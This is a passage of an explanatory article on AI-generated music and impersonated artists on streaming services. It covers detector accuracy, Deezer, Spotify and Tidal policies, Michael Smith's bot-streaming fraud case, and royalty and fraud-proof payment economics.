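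Free software can make these changes, and people speed up songs for TikTok without thinking about detectors. Deezer's working system may be more robust than the published ones, but in December 2026 the company admitted that AI tracks can still get through if uploaders use tools that remove the traces, as Houghton (2026) reported in *Leaked Label Report Exposes Unlabeled AI Music on Streamers*.

A detector has to learn each generator's pattern, so it can miss songs from new ones. Dugelay and colleagues tested SpecTTTra, a detector that other researchers had trained on older Suno and Udio songs. It caught nearly every song from Suno 3.5 but only about 23% of those from Suno 5. Deezer says it has made significant progress on recognising songs from generators it has no examples from, but gives no figure.

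Songs that are only partly AI are even harder to classify. In *Detection of AI-generated stems within hybrid human-AI music*, Rigaud, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues (2026) separated the vocals from the backing in 150 songs, ran one part or the other through a decoder like those in music generators, and recombined the two. At equal volume settings, the 2025 detector labelled 99% of the songs with a real singer over an AI backing as fully AI, but only 55% of those with an AI voice over a real backing. The researchers think this is because drums and other backing instruments usually dominate the high frequencies that the detector examines. When they turned the AI voice down by 12 decibels, the 55% fell to 12%.

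Voice imitations also often consist of an AI voice over human music. Walker of HAVEN said that he used Suno only to transform his voice on "I Run." If so, a detector of this type might or might not have flagged the song.

Rigaud and colleagues also built a system that judges the voice and the backing separately. When a real singer performed over an AI backing, it mistook the voice for AI 26% of the time, compared with 95% for the obvious approach of splitting the song and testing each part. They want anyone using such a system to offer a way to challenge its results, especially where a mistake costs an artist money.

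AI-generated music is harder to detect on television than on streaming services, because people talk over it. In *Assessing AI-generated music detection in real-world broadcast monitoring*, López-Ayala, Garcia de la Cruz and colleagues (2026) tested two detectors. Both scored 0.99 out of 1 on clean tracks. On 40 hours of real broadcasts, one scored 0.19 and the other, trained on music mixed with speech, scored 0.47. Streaming services receive the clean file, so these results matter more to the organisations that collect royalties from broadcasters.

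### Uploads and listening on Deezer

In January 2025 Deezer was receiving about 10,000 AI tracks a day, according to Tech Newsday's *Deezer says AI songs now make up 44% of daily uploads* (2026). The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026) reports that their share of new music rose from roughly 10% that month to 18% in April and 34% in November. By April 2026 Deezer was receiving about 75,000 a day, or 44% of uploads. In June the average was 90,000 a day, and on the busiest days AI tracks made up more than half of uploads.

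These figures imply that non-AI uploads hardly changed, going from about 90,000 a day in January 2025 to 95,000 in April 2026, so nearly all the growth came from AI.

AI tracks account for 1% to 3% of streams on Deezer. The company found that up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, compared with 8% across its whole catalogue. It excludes fraudulent streams, which include bot streams and other manipulation, from its royalty calculation.

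Between 100 and 300 of every 10,000 streams on Deezer are of AI tracks. If 85% of those are fraudulent, 15 to 45 are genuine, or 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams. This is approximate because it combines a fraud rate from 2025 with a share of streams from 2026. The genuine share may also be higher, since "up to 85%" is a maximum.

By the same figures, most fraud on Deezer does not involve detected AI music. About 800 of the 10,000 streams (8%) are fraudulent, and AI tracks account for 85 to 255 of them.

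Deezer credits its recommendation policy for AI music's low share of listening. That is hard to confirm, because Deezer has published no figure for AI listening from before the policy, and services with different policies have similar numbers. AI-generated music makes up a third of new uploads to Apple Music but gets less than 0.5% of listening, according to *Apple Music's Big AI Test* (Barmack, 2026). Wu and colleagues' estimate for Spotify, about 0.3% of royalties, dates from before Spotify's rule on AI Personas. Most AI uploads would probably get almost no plays on any service.

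Recommendations could still make a large difference to the few AI tracks that catch on. In the summer of 2025, The Velvet Sundown, an AI project posing as a human band, gained millions of streams within weeks. Michigan Public reported that its songs were appearing in Discover Weekly, a personalised Spotify playlist, and in other people's playlists with hundreds of thousands of followers.

### Why the genuine plays are not a count of accidental streams

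Many of the plays in the 0.15% to 0.45% are probably not accidental streams, so the figure does not measure the share of listening that AI imitators divert from real artists. Some people choose AI music, and others, as with the country covers, never think about who is singing. Some of the remaining plays may also come from bots that Deezer failed to catch.

The figure also leaves out accidental streams of anything the software didn't flag, including part-human songs, altered tracks and fakes made without AI. The number of accidental streams on Deezer could therefore be higher or lower. Nobody has published a count, and Deezer's data could not supply one, because the software examines the audio and can't detect whether a listener mistook the artist.

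### Detecting AI is not detecting impersonation

Whether a machine made a track and whether the track pretends to be somebody else's are separate questions. These examples show the four combinations:

| | Under the maker's own or an invented name | Under a real artist's name |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | Breaking Rust, an AI country act | "Orca," on Emily Portman's pages |
| Made without AI | Most music | Stolen demos released as "Sister Solana" |

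Breaking Rust's biography on Tidal described its country music as AI-generated, according to 404 Media's *Tidal says it won't pay royalties for AI-generated music*. An AI detector would treat this music the same way as "Orca," although listeners would not be hearing it under a false name. The detector would not flag the SZA demos or any other fake made without AI.

Deezer's policy partly helps an artist in Portman's position. If the software flags the fake, Deezer won't recommend it to her fans, though anyone who opens her page or searches for her name can still find it. They would learn from the tag that the music was AI-generated, but not that Portman had nothing to do with it. Some fans who saw the tag on her own page might conclude that she had started using AI.

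The uploader can also still get paid. Deezer withholds royalties for fraudulent streams, but it says that no longer paying for AI music in general is a possible future step that needs careful thought. In July 2026 it announced that it would delete AI tracks used for streaming fraud and those that nobody had streamed for at least six months, but neither group includes fakes that real fans play by mistake.

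### The Ipsos listening test

In November 2025, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people for Deezer in the United States, Canada, Brazil, Britain, France, the Netherlands, Germany and Japan. In a blind test with three songs, two AI-generated and one real, 97% could not tell the difference.

Deezer's summary of this result doesn't include the scoring rule. If passing meant labelling all three songs correctly, the 3% pass rate was much lower than the 12.5% expected from random guessing. One possible explanation is that most people assume a competent song has a human singer, which would make them wrong about the two AI songs. Counting "don't know" as a failure would also lower the pass rate.

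Ipsos tested whether people could recognise AI music, but a fan on an artist's page has to judge whether a track is by that artist. Fans who know the artist can do much better than the people Ipsos tested, as Josh Kaufman's did when a crude fake appeared on his page. Listeners who thought they heard Jorja Smith on "I Run" did worse in a sense, because they mistook an AI voice for a particular singer's.

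In the same survey, 80% wanted clear labels on wholly AI-generated music, and 52% thought AI songs should stay out of the main charts. Among streaming users, 73% wanted to know if a service was recommending wholly AI-generated music. Deezer has a commercial interest in these answers because it has licensed its detector to other companies since January 2026. Billboard uses the detector to identify AI tracks in its charts.

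### Spotify's judgement of profiles

Spotify's AI Persona badge depends on who the artist appears to be. It began appearing in mid-September 2026 on profiles, in search results and beside tracks in playlists. Artists can declare an AI identity, and Spotify also checks profiles for names and pictures that seem to present a photorealistic, AI-generated person. Spotify started with profiles above a certain audience size, and artists can appeal the badge. Listeners who follow an AI Persona can still get its music in their recommendations.

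Spotify says the badge is "not about how the music was made." A real person who generates every song with Suno under their own name and photograph wouldn't get one.

Spotify also removed 50 million "slop and spam" tracks from recommendations, using a different test. It chose tracks partly by how often listeners skipped them and which ones they reported, according to *Spotify Excludes 50M AI Slop Tracks from Recommendations* (Houghton, 2026). That should catch birdsong on a pop singer's page fairly quickly. It would be less likely to catch "Orca," which at least one fan loved, and fewer people will skip a better imitation.

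It is unclear how many of the 50 million are AI-generated, since spam can be made with or without AI. In October 2026 Spotify also said that it had completely removed more than 75 million spam tracks, according to McNeal (2026) in *Spotify's war on AI slop has already wiped tens of millions*. But Music Business Worldwide had reported the same number in September 2025, in *Spotify has deleted 75m+ 'spammy tracks'*. Spotify may have removed another 75 million or may have been repeating its earlier total.

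### Tidal's ban

Tidal went further than Deezer. In June 2026 it announced that wholly AI-generated music would stop earning royalties from 15 July. Separately, it would block or remove AI tracks that impersonated artists, as Mixdown's *Tidal will stop paying royalties on 100% AI-generated music from July 15* describes. On 24 November it announced a full ban, with removals starting on 9 December, though music made with some help from AI can stay.

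Tidal's reasons were partly the same as Deezer's. In *Tidal Music takes a stand against AI music* (Giella, 2026), the company said that wholly AI-generated tracks made up 43% of deliveries over the previous 90 days and more than 60% on 6 November, its worst day. *A Major Music Streaming Service Announces Sweeping AI Music Ban* (Catlin, 2026) reports that about 94% of the AI songs came from Suno.

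Tidal had also taken down more than 65,000 tracks that it suspected of impersonating artists by name. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Tidal is banning AI-generated music entirely* that Tidal expects the ban to remove 29 million tracks, or about 450 for every suspected impersonation. The comparison is loose because the 65,000 includes only fakes that Tidal noticed and excludes soundalikes under other names. Still, the great majority of the tracks that Tidal is deleting probably don't impersonate real artists.

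For an artist in Portman's position, Tidal's ban is better than Deezer's policy if the software recognises the fake, because the fake disappears from her page and from search. The ban is worse for musicians whose work is wrongly flagged, because they lose the release and not just recommendations. Tidal's rule also depends on telling wholly AI-generated songs from partly AI-generated ones, which the 2025 detector did very badly in Rigaud and colleagues' test. If Tidal's software has the same weakness, a singer who used Suno for the backing could lose a song that the policy allows.

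Other services besides Tidal ban AI music. Qobuz, a smaller service known for high-quality audio, prohibits wholly AI-generated content, and Bandcamp bans music made wholly or substantially with AI, according to The Fader's *Tidal cracked down on AI music* (2026).

### The leaked labelling report

On 7 December 2026 The Guardian published findings from a leaked report by one of the three major record companies, which it did not name. AI tracks with millions of plays were still on Spotify, Apple Music, YouTube, Deezer and Tidal without an AI label, and a release could be labelled on one service but not on another. The examples included the AI acts Sienna Rose and Enlly Blue.

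The report rated Deezer the most consistent at labelling, which fits with its use of detection software on everything it receives. Apple Music relies largely on labels and distributors to declare AI music, and told The Guardian it was asking them to check the tracks in question and update the tags. Ed Newton-Rex, a former technology executive who campaigns on copyright, called the services' approach "very permissive" and said they still depended too heavily on uploaders to disclose their use of AI. An uploader who impersonates Emily Portman has no reason to disclose using Suno.

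The leaked report came from record companies, which are not neutral because they compete with AI music for listeners and royalties, but the services mostly did not dispute its examples. YouTube labelled the tracks The Guardian had raised, and Deezer said a future update would probably catch the ones it had missed. Spotify said it labels AI Personas only where listeners might mistake them for human. But according to Houghton, some of the profiles The Guardian had flagged presented themselves as human musicians, and Spotify had not labelled them when the article came out.

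## What accidental streams pay, compared with Michael Smith's bots

Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, collected millions of dollars in royalties on AI-generated tracks that his own bots played. He invented his artists rather than imitating real ones. They had names like "Calm Baseball" and songs like "Zygotic Washstands," so no fan could have mistaken them for a favourite band. Nobody has counted accidental streams, but prosecutors published detailed figures for Smith's bots, which allow a rough comparison of the two as businesses.

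Smith did the basic arithmetic himself. In October 2017 he emailed himself a breakdown, which prosecutors later quoted in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), his indictment. He had 52 accounts with cloud computing services, and each ran 20 bot accounts on the streaming services:

52 × 20 = 1,040 bot accounts

1,040 × 636 songs a day = 661,440 streams a day

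661,440 × $0.005 = $3,307.20 a day

At half a cent a play, Smith's bots earned about $1.2 million a year. Each account played 636 songs a day, or one every two and a quarter minutes, day and night. It earned about $95 a month, while a subscription cost around $10, or less on the family plans that Smith bought. Complete Music Update's *American man pleads guilty to multi million dollar streaming fraud* called this the classic ruse, since the royalties exceed the subscription costs until somebody catches the fraudster.

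Smith later had as many as 10,000 active bot accounts. In one month of 2023 they produced 80.9 million streams, according to WSOC-TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026). At the 2017 pace per account, that many streams would take more than 4,000 accounts running all month.

### Why Smith needed hundreds of thousands of songs

Smith could always open more accounts, but he ran short of songs. A song with a billion plays and no fans would have attracted attention, so he had to spread the plays across many songs. "If we get too many streams on one song it comes down," he wrote to a conspirator in May 2019.

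Smith first used a music publicist's catalogue, then tried selling fake streams to other musicians, but neither gave him enough songs. In 2018 he began working with the head of an AI music company, who agreed to supply between 1,000 and 10,000 songs a month. The supplier told Smith they were making "instant music", not "music". By June 2019 Smith was reporting 88 million streams in total and about $110,000 a month.

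He also used private networks to hide that the accounts all ran from his home. He paid for the accounts with debit cards issued to dozens of invented employees, spending more than $1.3 million of his royalties on the cards.

In 2018 one distributor told Smith that several services had reported abuse and that it would remove his releases. He replied that this was "absolutely wrong and crazy!" Smith claimed the compositions as well as the recordings, so he collected royalties on both. In the spring of 2023 the Mechanical Licensing Collective, which pays songwriters for streaming in the United States, stopped paying him. His representatives insisted that he was the human author of the songs.

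### The guilty plea and the sentence

Prosecutors originally accused Smith of taking more than $10 million. He had boasted in an email of making $12 million from 4 billion streams since 2019, which works out at 0.3 cents a stream, well below the half cent he had expected.

On 19 March 2026, Smith pleaded guilty to one count of conspiracy to commit wire fraud, which carried a maximum sentence of five years. He agreed to forfeit $8,091,843.64, according to *North Carolina Man Pleads Guilty in $8 Million AI Streaming Fraud Case* (Curcio, 2026). On 6 October, Judge John Koeltl sentenced him to 18 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). The announcement describes the scheme as "super intelligence"-assisted, which overstates what a 2018 song generator could do.

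Prosecutors had wanted a sentence closer to four years for Smith. Cooke (2026), in *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster*, described the case as the first conviction of a streaming fraudster in the United States. Lopatto reported in 2024 that a Danish court had already sentenced a man to 18 months for taking about $300,000 with bots.

No one is known to have been criminally charged for putting fakes on the pages of Emily Portman, Blaze Foley and the others. Someone who tells a distributor they are Foley in order to collect royalties is also lying for money, and might in principle be guilty of wire fraud. But prosecutors would have to find that person first, and the sum might be a few hundred dollars. The Music Fights Fraud Alliance, an industry group, told the judge that people commit streaming fraud partly because they see little legal risk, and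 the risk for impersonators does seem to have been low so far.

### Spotify's $60,000

Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify: We accounted for less than 1% of $10m* reports Spotify's claim that only about $60,000 of the $10 million came from its service. Spotify typically has about half of all streams, so if Smith had spread his bots in proportion to each service's share and every service had paid him the same rate, he would have made about $5 million there. Spotify presented the difference as proof that its defences work.

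They may well have worked, but there are other possible explanations. Smith chose where to send his bots, and Apple Music and Amazon Music pay roughly twice as much per stream as Spotify. He may also have moved elsewhere after one service, which the indictment does not name, accused him of fraud in March 2019 and withheld money. The charges do not break down the royalties by service, so Spotify's figure is the only one available.

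### What one mistaken play earns

An accidental stream earns the same as any other play. Under pro-rata payment, the amount changes from month to month, but reasonable averages are available. Music 3.0's *Here's How Much 1,000 Streams Makes In 2026* (2026) used a calculator from the law firm Manatt, Phelps & Phillips, which estimated that 1,000 Spotify streams earn $3.76 for the recording, or $4.75 with the composition included. Relix's *Spotify Announce Record-Breaking Royalty Payouts in 2026 Loud & Clear Report* (2026) gave the same range as KGLW, $0.003 to $0.005 a stream, so $0.004 is a reasonable average for Spotify.

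At that rate, 35,000 plays earn $140. That is about one play for each listener King Lizard Wizard reached, although Spotify says it paid nothing on that profile. On the Manatt rates, 35,000 plays on a single service would earn these amounts before the distributor took any share:

| Service | AI cover, recording only | New song, recording and composition |
|---|---|---|
| Spotify | $132 | $166 |
| Apple Music | $235 | $293 |
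| Amazon Music | $268 | $343 |

In the 2024 averages that 9to5Mac took from the music company Duetti, Amazon also paid the most, at $8.80 per 1,000 streams, followed by Apple at $6.20. YouTube paid $4.80.

A track with fewer than 1,000 streams earns nothing on Spotify, and one that just reaches that threshold earns about $4. An uploader with 700 releases, about as many as Gupta Music had, would earn about $5,600 if each had 2,000 plays. But the threshold applies to each track, and Gupta Music put out albums. If listeners spread an album's 2,000 plays evenly over eight tracks, each track would have 250 and the whole catalogue would earn nothing on Spotify. The uploader would earn more from singles, or from albums whose first track gets most of the plays.

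### Why both schemes depend on volume

Smith needed many songs to hide his bots' plays. An uploader relying on accidental streams needs many songs because each fake has a limited audience and may disappear within days, and the uploader cannot make a Portman fan play it again.

At $0.004 a play, accidental streams would have to total 27.5 million a month to match the $110,000 a month that Smith reported in 2019. That would take nearly 800 fakes a month with 35,000 plays each. Smith's bots could produce 35,000 plays in under 20 minutes at their 2023 rate.

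Accidental streams are much cheaper to get, though. Smith paid for the accounts that listened to his songs, while deceived fans pay for their own subscriptions. Wu and colleagues estimate that a year's subscriptions to a song generator and a distributor cost $126, which an uploader recovers after 31,500 paid plays. Nearly all income after that is profit, even if most of the uploads fail. Luke Temple of Here We Go Magic told Michigan Public that the uploaders seemed "to cast a really wide net and collect some pennies." Lopatto noted that there are more than 100 streaming platforms, so the same song can earn a little on each.

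The 1,000-stream rule makes it harder to earn money from accidental streams, but an uploader can make up the shortfall with bots. A fake with 900 accidental streams needs only 100 bot streams to qualify, and those would be hard to notice among the real ones. There is no evidence that any of the known impersonators did this. The gain is about $4 per track, so it would only make sense for someone with a very large catalogue.

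### Why human plays are harder to filter

Smith had to disguise accounts that played music around the clock. Accidental streams come from people whose accounts don't show that pattern and probably have plenty of plays of the real artist.

The rules against fake streams do not fit accidental streams well either. Spotify targets streams that don't reflect "genuine user listening intent," according to MusicRadar's *Spotify is the highest paying retailer globally*. A fan who plays "Orca" on Portman's page intends to listen to music, though not to an imitation. One of Smith's distributors defined manipulation more narrowly, as plays that do not represent "bona fide end-user listening" by genuine consumers. A mistaken fan is a genuine consumer, so an accidental stream is not manipulated under that definition, even though the uploader broke a rule about impersonation.

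Accidental streams are almost impossible to detect one by one, so a service has to find the fake track, for example through a report. It can then easily refuse to pay for all the track's plays, as Spotify said it had done with King Lizard Wizard and the first version of "I Run." With bots, it may have to separate false plays from real ones on the same song.

Spotify also fines distributors or labels when it finds too many fraudulent streams, which gives distributors a reason to turn away customers who use bots. An impostor whose plays all come from real fans would not trigger this fine.

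### What the imitated artist loses

How much the real artist loses depends on what the listener would have played otherwise. Suppose a service has a $1 million royalty pool and 250 million streams in a month, so each stream is worth $0.004. An artist with 1 million of those streams earns $4,000.

In the first case, 10,000 fans play a fake once each when they would have played the artist. The total stays at 250 million, and the artist has 990,000 streams and earns $3,960. In the second case, the 10,000 plays are extra ones that nobody would otherwise have made. The artist still has 1 million streams, but the total has risen to 250,010,000:

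$1,000,000 × 1,000,000 ÷ 250,010,000 = $3,999.84

| | Real artist | Uploader of the fake | All other artists |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fake | $4,000.00 | $0 | $996,000.00 |
| 10,000 plays diverted | $3,960.00 | $40.00 | $996,000.00 |
| 10,000 plays added | $3,999.84 | $40.00 | $995,960.16 |

The uploader earns $40 either way. If the plays are diverted from the artist, the artist loses the full $40. If they are additional plays, the artist loses 16 cents and everyone else together loses the other $39.84.

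In real cases, probably only some of the plays are diverted from the imitated artist. A fan who opens Portman's page to hear her and plays "Orca" has diverted a play from her. Someone who hears a false Sonny Criss single in Release Radar would probably have heard another artist's new song in its place, so that artist loses the play rather than Criss's estate. If a quarter of the 10,000 plays were diverted from the imitated artist and the rest were added, that artist would lose about $10.

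Nearly all bot streams are added plays, so Smith's lawyers could argue that his scheme had hardly affected any artist. That was close to true for any one artist. Smith's $8 million over about seven years is a little over $1 million a year, or roughly 0.01% of the more than $11 billion that Spotify alone paid out in 2025. If he had taken that share of every artist's income, a musician earning $50,000 a year from streaming would have lost about $5 a year. The prosecution and industry groups disputed the lawyers' argument, and the judge stressed that Smith had stolen millions of dollars over many years.

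With a fake on an artist's page, the total is small but one person may bear most of it.

### The same diversion under user-centric payment

Under user-centric payment, the loss depends on how much the deceived fans listen. Suppose each subscriber in the example puts $7 into the pool. About 143,000 subscribers then supply the $1,000,000, and they average 1,750 plays a month. This is what the artist loses when fans play a fake 10,000 times in place of the artist's own songs:

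| Each deceived fan's plays that month | Loss under pro-rata | Loss under user-centric |
|---|---|---|
| 350 | $40 | $200 |
| 1,750 | $40 | $40 |
| 3,500 | $40 | $20 |

Each play by a light listener is worth $7 ÷ 350, or two cents, so an artist whose fans play music only now and then would lose five times as much to the same fake.

The difference is even larger for added plays. Suppose 10,000 light listeners, who each play the real artist 35 times out of 350, also play the fake once, bringing each listener's total to 351. The artist loses 16 cents under pro-rata payment but about $20 under user-centric payment, because the fake's money then comes from the fees of the artist's own fans. User-centric payment would have ruined Smith's scheme, but it could cost some imitated artists more than pro-rata payment does.

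### Yu's defence of pro-rata payment

Economists have studied payment rules mostly as a defence against people like Smith. Yu (2026), in *On click-fraud under pro-rata revenue sharing rule*, argues that pro-rata payment resists fraud better than critics think. In Yu's model, artists can buy fake subscribers. Each one costs at least the price of a subscription and produces some plays that the service fails to detect. If there are few enough of these plays, no artist gains by cheating, whatever the others do.

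For an artist with almost no real plays, the condition comes down to whether a fake account pays for itself:

undetected plays per fake account ≤ average plays per real subscriber × (cost of a fake account ÷ part of a subscription paid to artists)

In the example above, the average is 1,750 plays and $7 of each subscription goes to artists. If a fake account costs $12, the limit is 1,750 × 12 ÷ 7 = 3,000 plays a month, which earn exactly $12 at $0.004 a play. Artists with more real plays have less reason to cheat, because fake plays also lower the value of their real ones.

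Smith's accounts made about 19,000 plays a month each, more than six times that limit. Yu calls this situation strong fraud technology and proves that even then the number of fake plays stays bounded, since each new one lowers the value of all the others until buying more is no longer profitable. But with Smith's figures in the example, and none of his plays detected, the bound would be almost 13 fake plays for every real one. In this model, pro-rata payment survives mainly when the service is already good at catching bots.

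Yu also considers a mixed rule that shares part of the pool pro-rata and the rest by the user-centric method. In the same example, this rule removes the temptation entirely only if the pro-rata part is no more than about 7% of the pool.

Spotify's 1,000-stream threshold may even backfire, according to Yu. If a service sets the threshold slightly above the level cheats would have reached anyway, the cheats buy more fake plays to qualify, which leaves every artist worse off. Yu does not work out what happens with much higher thresholds.

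### Rules that remove the profit from bots

Ghosh, Neoh and colleagues (2025), in *Fraud-Proof Revenue Division on Subscription Platforms*, started from Smith's case and looked for payment rules under which bots could never be profitable. They call a rule fraud-proof if adding fake users cannot raise the cheat's income by more than those users' subscriptions cost. A second test, bribery-proofness, covers real users whom an artist pays to change their listening. This test extends Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero's click-fraud-proofness to groups of artists, who together may gain at most the price of one subscription for each user who changes.

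Pro-rata payment fails both tests. User-centric payment passes them, but it pays artists very different amounts per stream. The researchers prove that some of this is unavoidable, because any rule that puts a fixed limit on these differences must fail both tests.

They propose a compromise called ScaledUserProp. Every play has the same price until a subscriber's plays use up the subscription fee, and after that the full fee is divided among all of their plays. The service takes its cut mostly from people who listen little. Ana and Ben, from the first example of payment methods, play 10 and 90 tracks a month. If each pays $10 and the service keeps $6 of the total, the price comes to 40 cents a play. Ana's folk singer gets $4 for her ten plays. Ben's plays would come to more than his fee, so his pop group gets his whole $10.

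| Rule | Folk singer | Pop group | Loss if one of Ana's plays goes to a fake | Loss if one of Ben's does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-rata | $1.40 | $12.60 | $0.14 | $0.14 |
| User-centric | $7.00 | $7.00 | $0.70 | $0.08 |
| ScaledUserProp | $4.00 | $10.00 | $0.40 | $0.11 |

A bot account can never earn more than its own fee under this rule, so running one makes no profit. Ghosh and colleagues also tested the rule on the listening histories of about 583,000 people. Pay per stream was more even than under the other fraud-proof rules, especially when the service kept a larger cut.

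The researchers also argue against pro-rata payment because it makes fraud hard to find. A cheat can spread fake plays over several invented artists, so a service has to search for suspicious groups of artists. The researchers prove that finding the worst group of a given size is NP-hard, meaning no known method does it quickly in every case. A service could still find many cheats with approximate methods, as services already do.

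Neither paper covers deceived listeners. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that someone could profit from fake artists by attracting real users, but they call the question of whether this breaks a service's rules "a separate issue beyond our scope." Yu assumes that real subscribers' listening doesn't change and that cheats can only buy new accounts.

The results are also hard to apply to impostors. Yu's cheats stop when another fake account costs more than it earns, but an impostor pays nothing for a deceived fan. Bribery-proofness is a closer match, since a deceived fan, like a bribed user, has changed what they play. Under a bribery-proof rule, the uploader could gain at most one subscription for each such fan. That limit deters a briber, who has to pay for the subscription, but not an impostor, because the fan has already paid for it.

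### How much money streaming fraud takes

Estimates of overall streaming fraud vary about tenfold. Batey, of the anti-fraud company Beatdapp, told Lopatto that fraud takes $2 billion to $3 billion a year from artists. His company benefits from a high figure, and the article doesn't explain how the estimate was made. Ghosh and colleagues cite $300 million a year from a 2021 publication. The lower estimate is about 1% of the $27.6 billion in streaming revenue that they give for 2023, and Batey's is 7% to 11%.

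Batey's range is plausible if it counts attempted fraud. Deezer classes about 8% of its streams as fraudulent, and 8% of $27.6 billion is $2.2 billion. But Deezer doesn't pay for the fraud it detects, and Spotify says it paid Smith very little. Multiplying fraudulent streams by an average royalty gives what the fraud would earn if no service caught any of it. The amount stolen must be smaller, but nobody outside the services can say by how much.

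At the $110,000 a month Smith reported in 2019, it would take about 1,500 operations the size of his to steal $2 billion a year. That many could exist worldwide, but his was the first such conviction in the United States. AI music on Spotify could not explain much of the $2 billion either. Wu and colleagues' estimate for early 2026 implies about $32 million a year, less than 2% of the total, and that includes plays by people who like the music. If billions are being stolen, most of the money must come from other services or from bots playing music that people made.

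These estimates all cover manipulated plays, so even an accurate total would leave out plays by fans who chose "Orca" by mistake.

### Where withheld royalties go

Spotify often says it paid no royalties on a fake, and RouteNote's *Spotify confirms no royalties paid to fake “King Gizzard” band after impersonation* (2025) called that a necessary step. Withholding royalties stops the impostor from profiting, but it does not necessarily send the money to the imitated artist.

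In the earlier example, fans diverted 10,000 plays from the artist to a fake. If the service finds the fake before paying out and excludes those plays from the total, it splits the $1,000,000 across 249,990,000 streams. The artist has 990,000 of them and earns $3,960.16. That recovers 16 cents of the lost $40, and the other $39.84 goes to everyone else in proportion to their streams. If the service refuses to pay the impostor but doesn't recalculate the shares, the artist gets nothing back. Spotify excludes artificial streams from its counts, but it does not seem to have said whether it also excludes a removed impersonator's plays.

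As Yu notes, only eligible tracks enter the pro-rata calculation, so money that would have gone to tracks below the 1,000-stream threshold goes to tracks above it. An unreported fake with 1,500 plays would receive a tiny part of that money, while a real singer's song with 900 plays would earn nothing. *Did the Spotify 1000 Stream Rule Cost Artists $47 Million?*, by van Veen, looked at what the rule cost independent artists in 2024.

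Streaming services share out their revenue each month, so Spotify could probably withhold a fake's earnings if it found the fake within a few weeks. If the fake stays up longer, the distributor may already have paid the uploader, and somebody would have to recover the money.

Smith has to give up his $8 million, but in the indictment prosecutors sought forfeiture to the United States, and there seems to be no public plan for dividing the money among musicians. Dividing it exactly would mean recalculating years of payments on several services, mostly to send people a few dollars each. Smith told the court he hoped to work in audio production after prison so he could pay the money back.

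Paying an imitated artist would be much simpler. The service has a record of how many times people played the fake and whose page it was on, so it could send the withheld money to that artist. It would overpay slightly, since some plays of the fake didn't replace plays of the artist's real songs, and it would need a rule for fakes like King Lizard Wizard that have their own pages. It would also have to watch for artists who arrange fakes of themselves and use bots to play them, though artists can already use bots to play their own songs. No service is known to have paid an artist this way.
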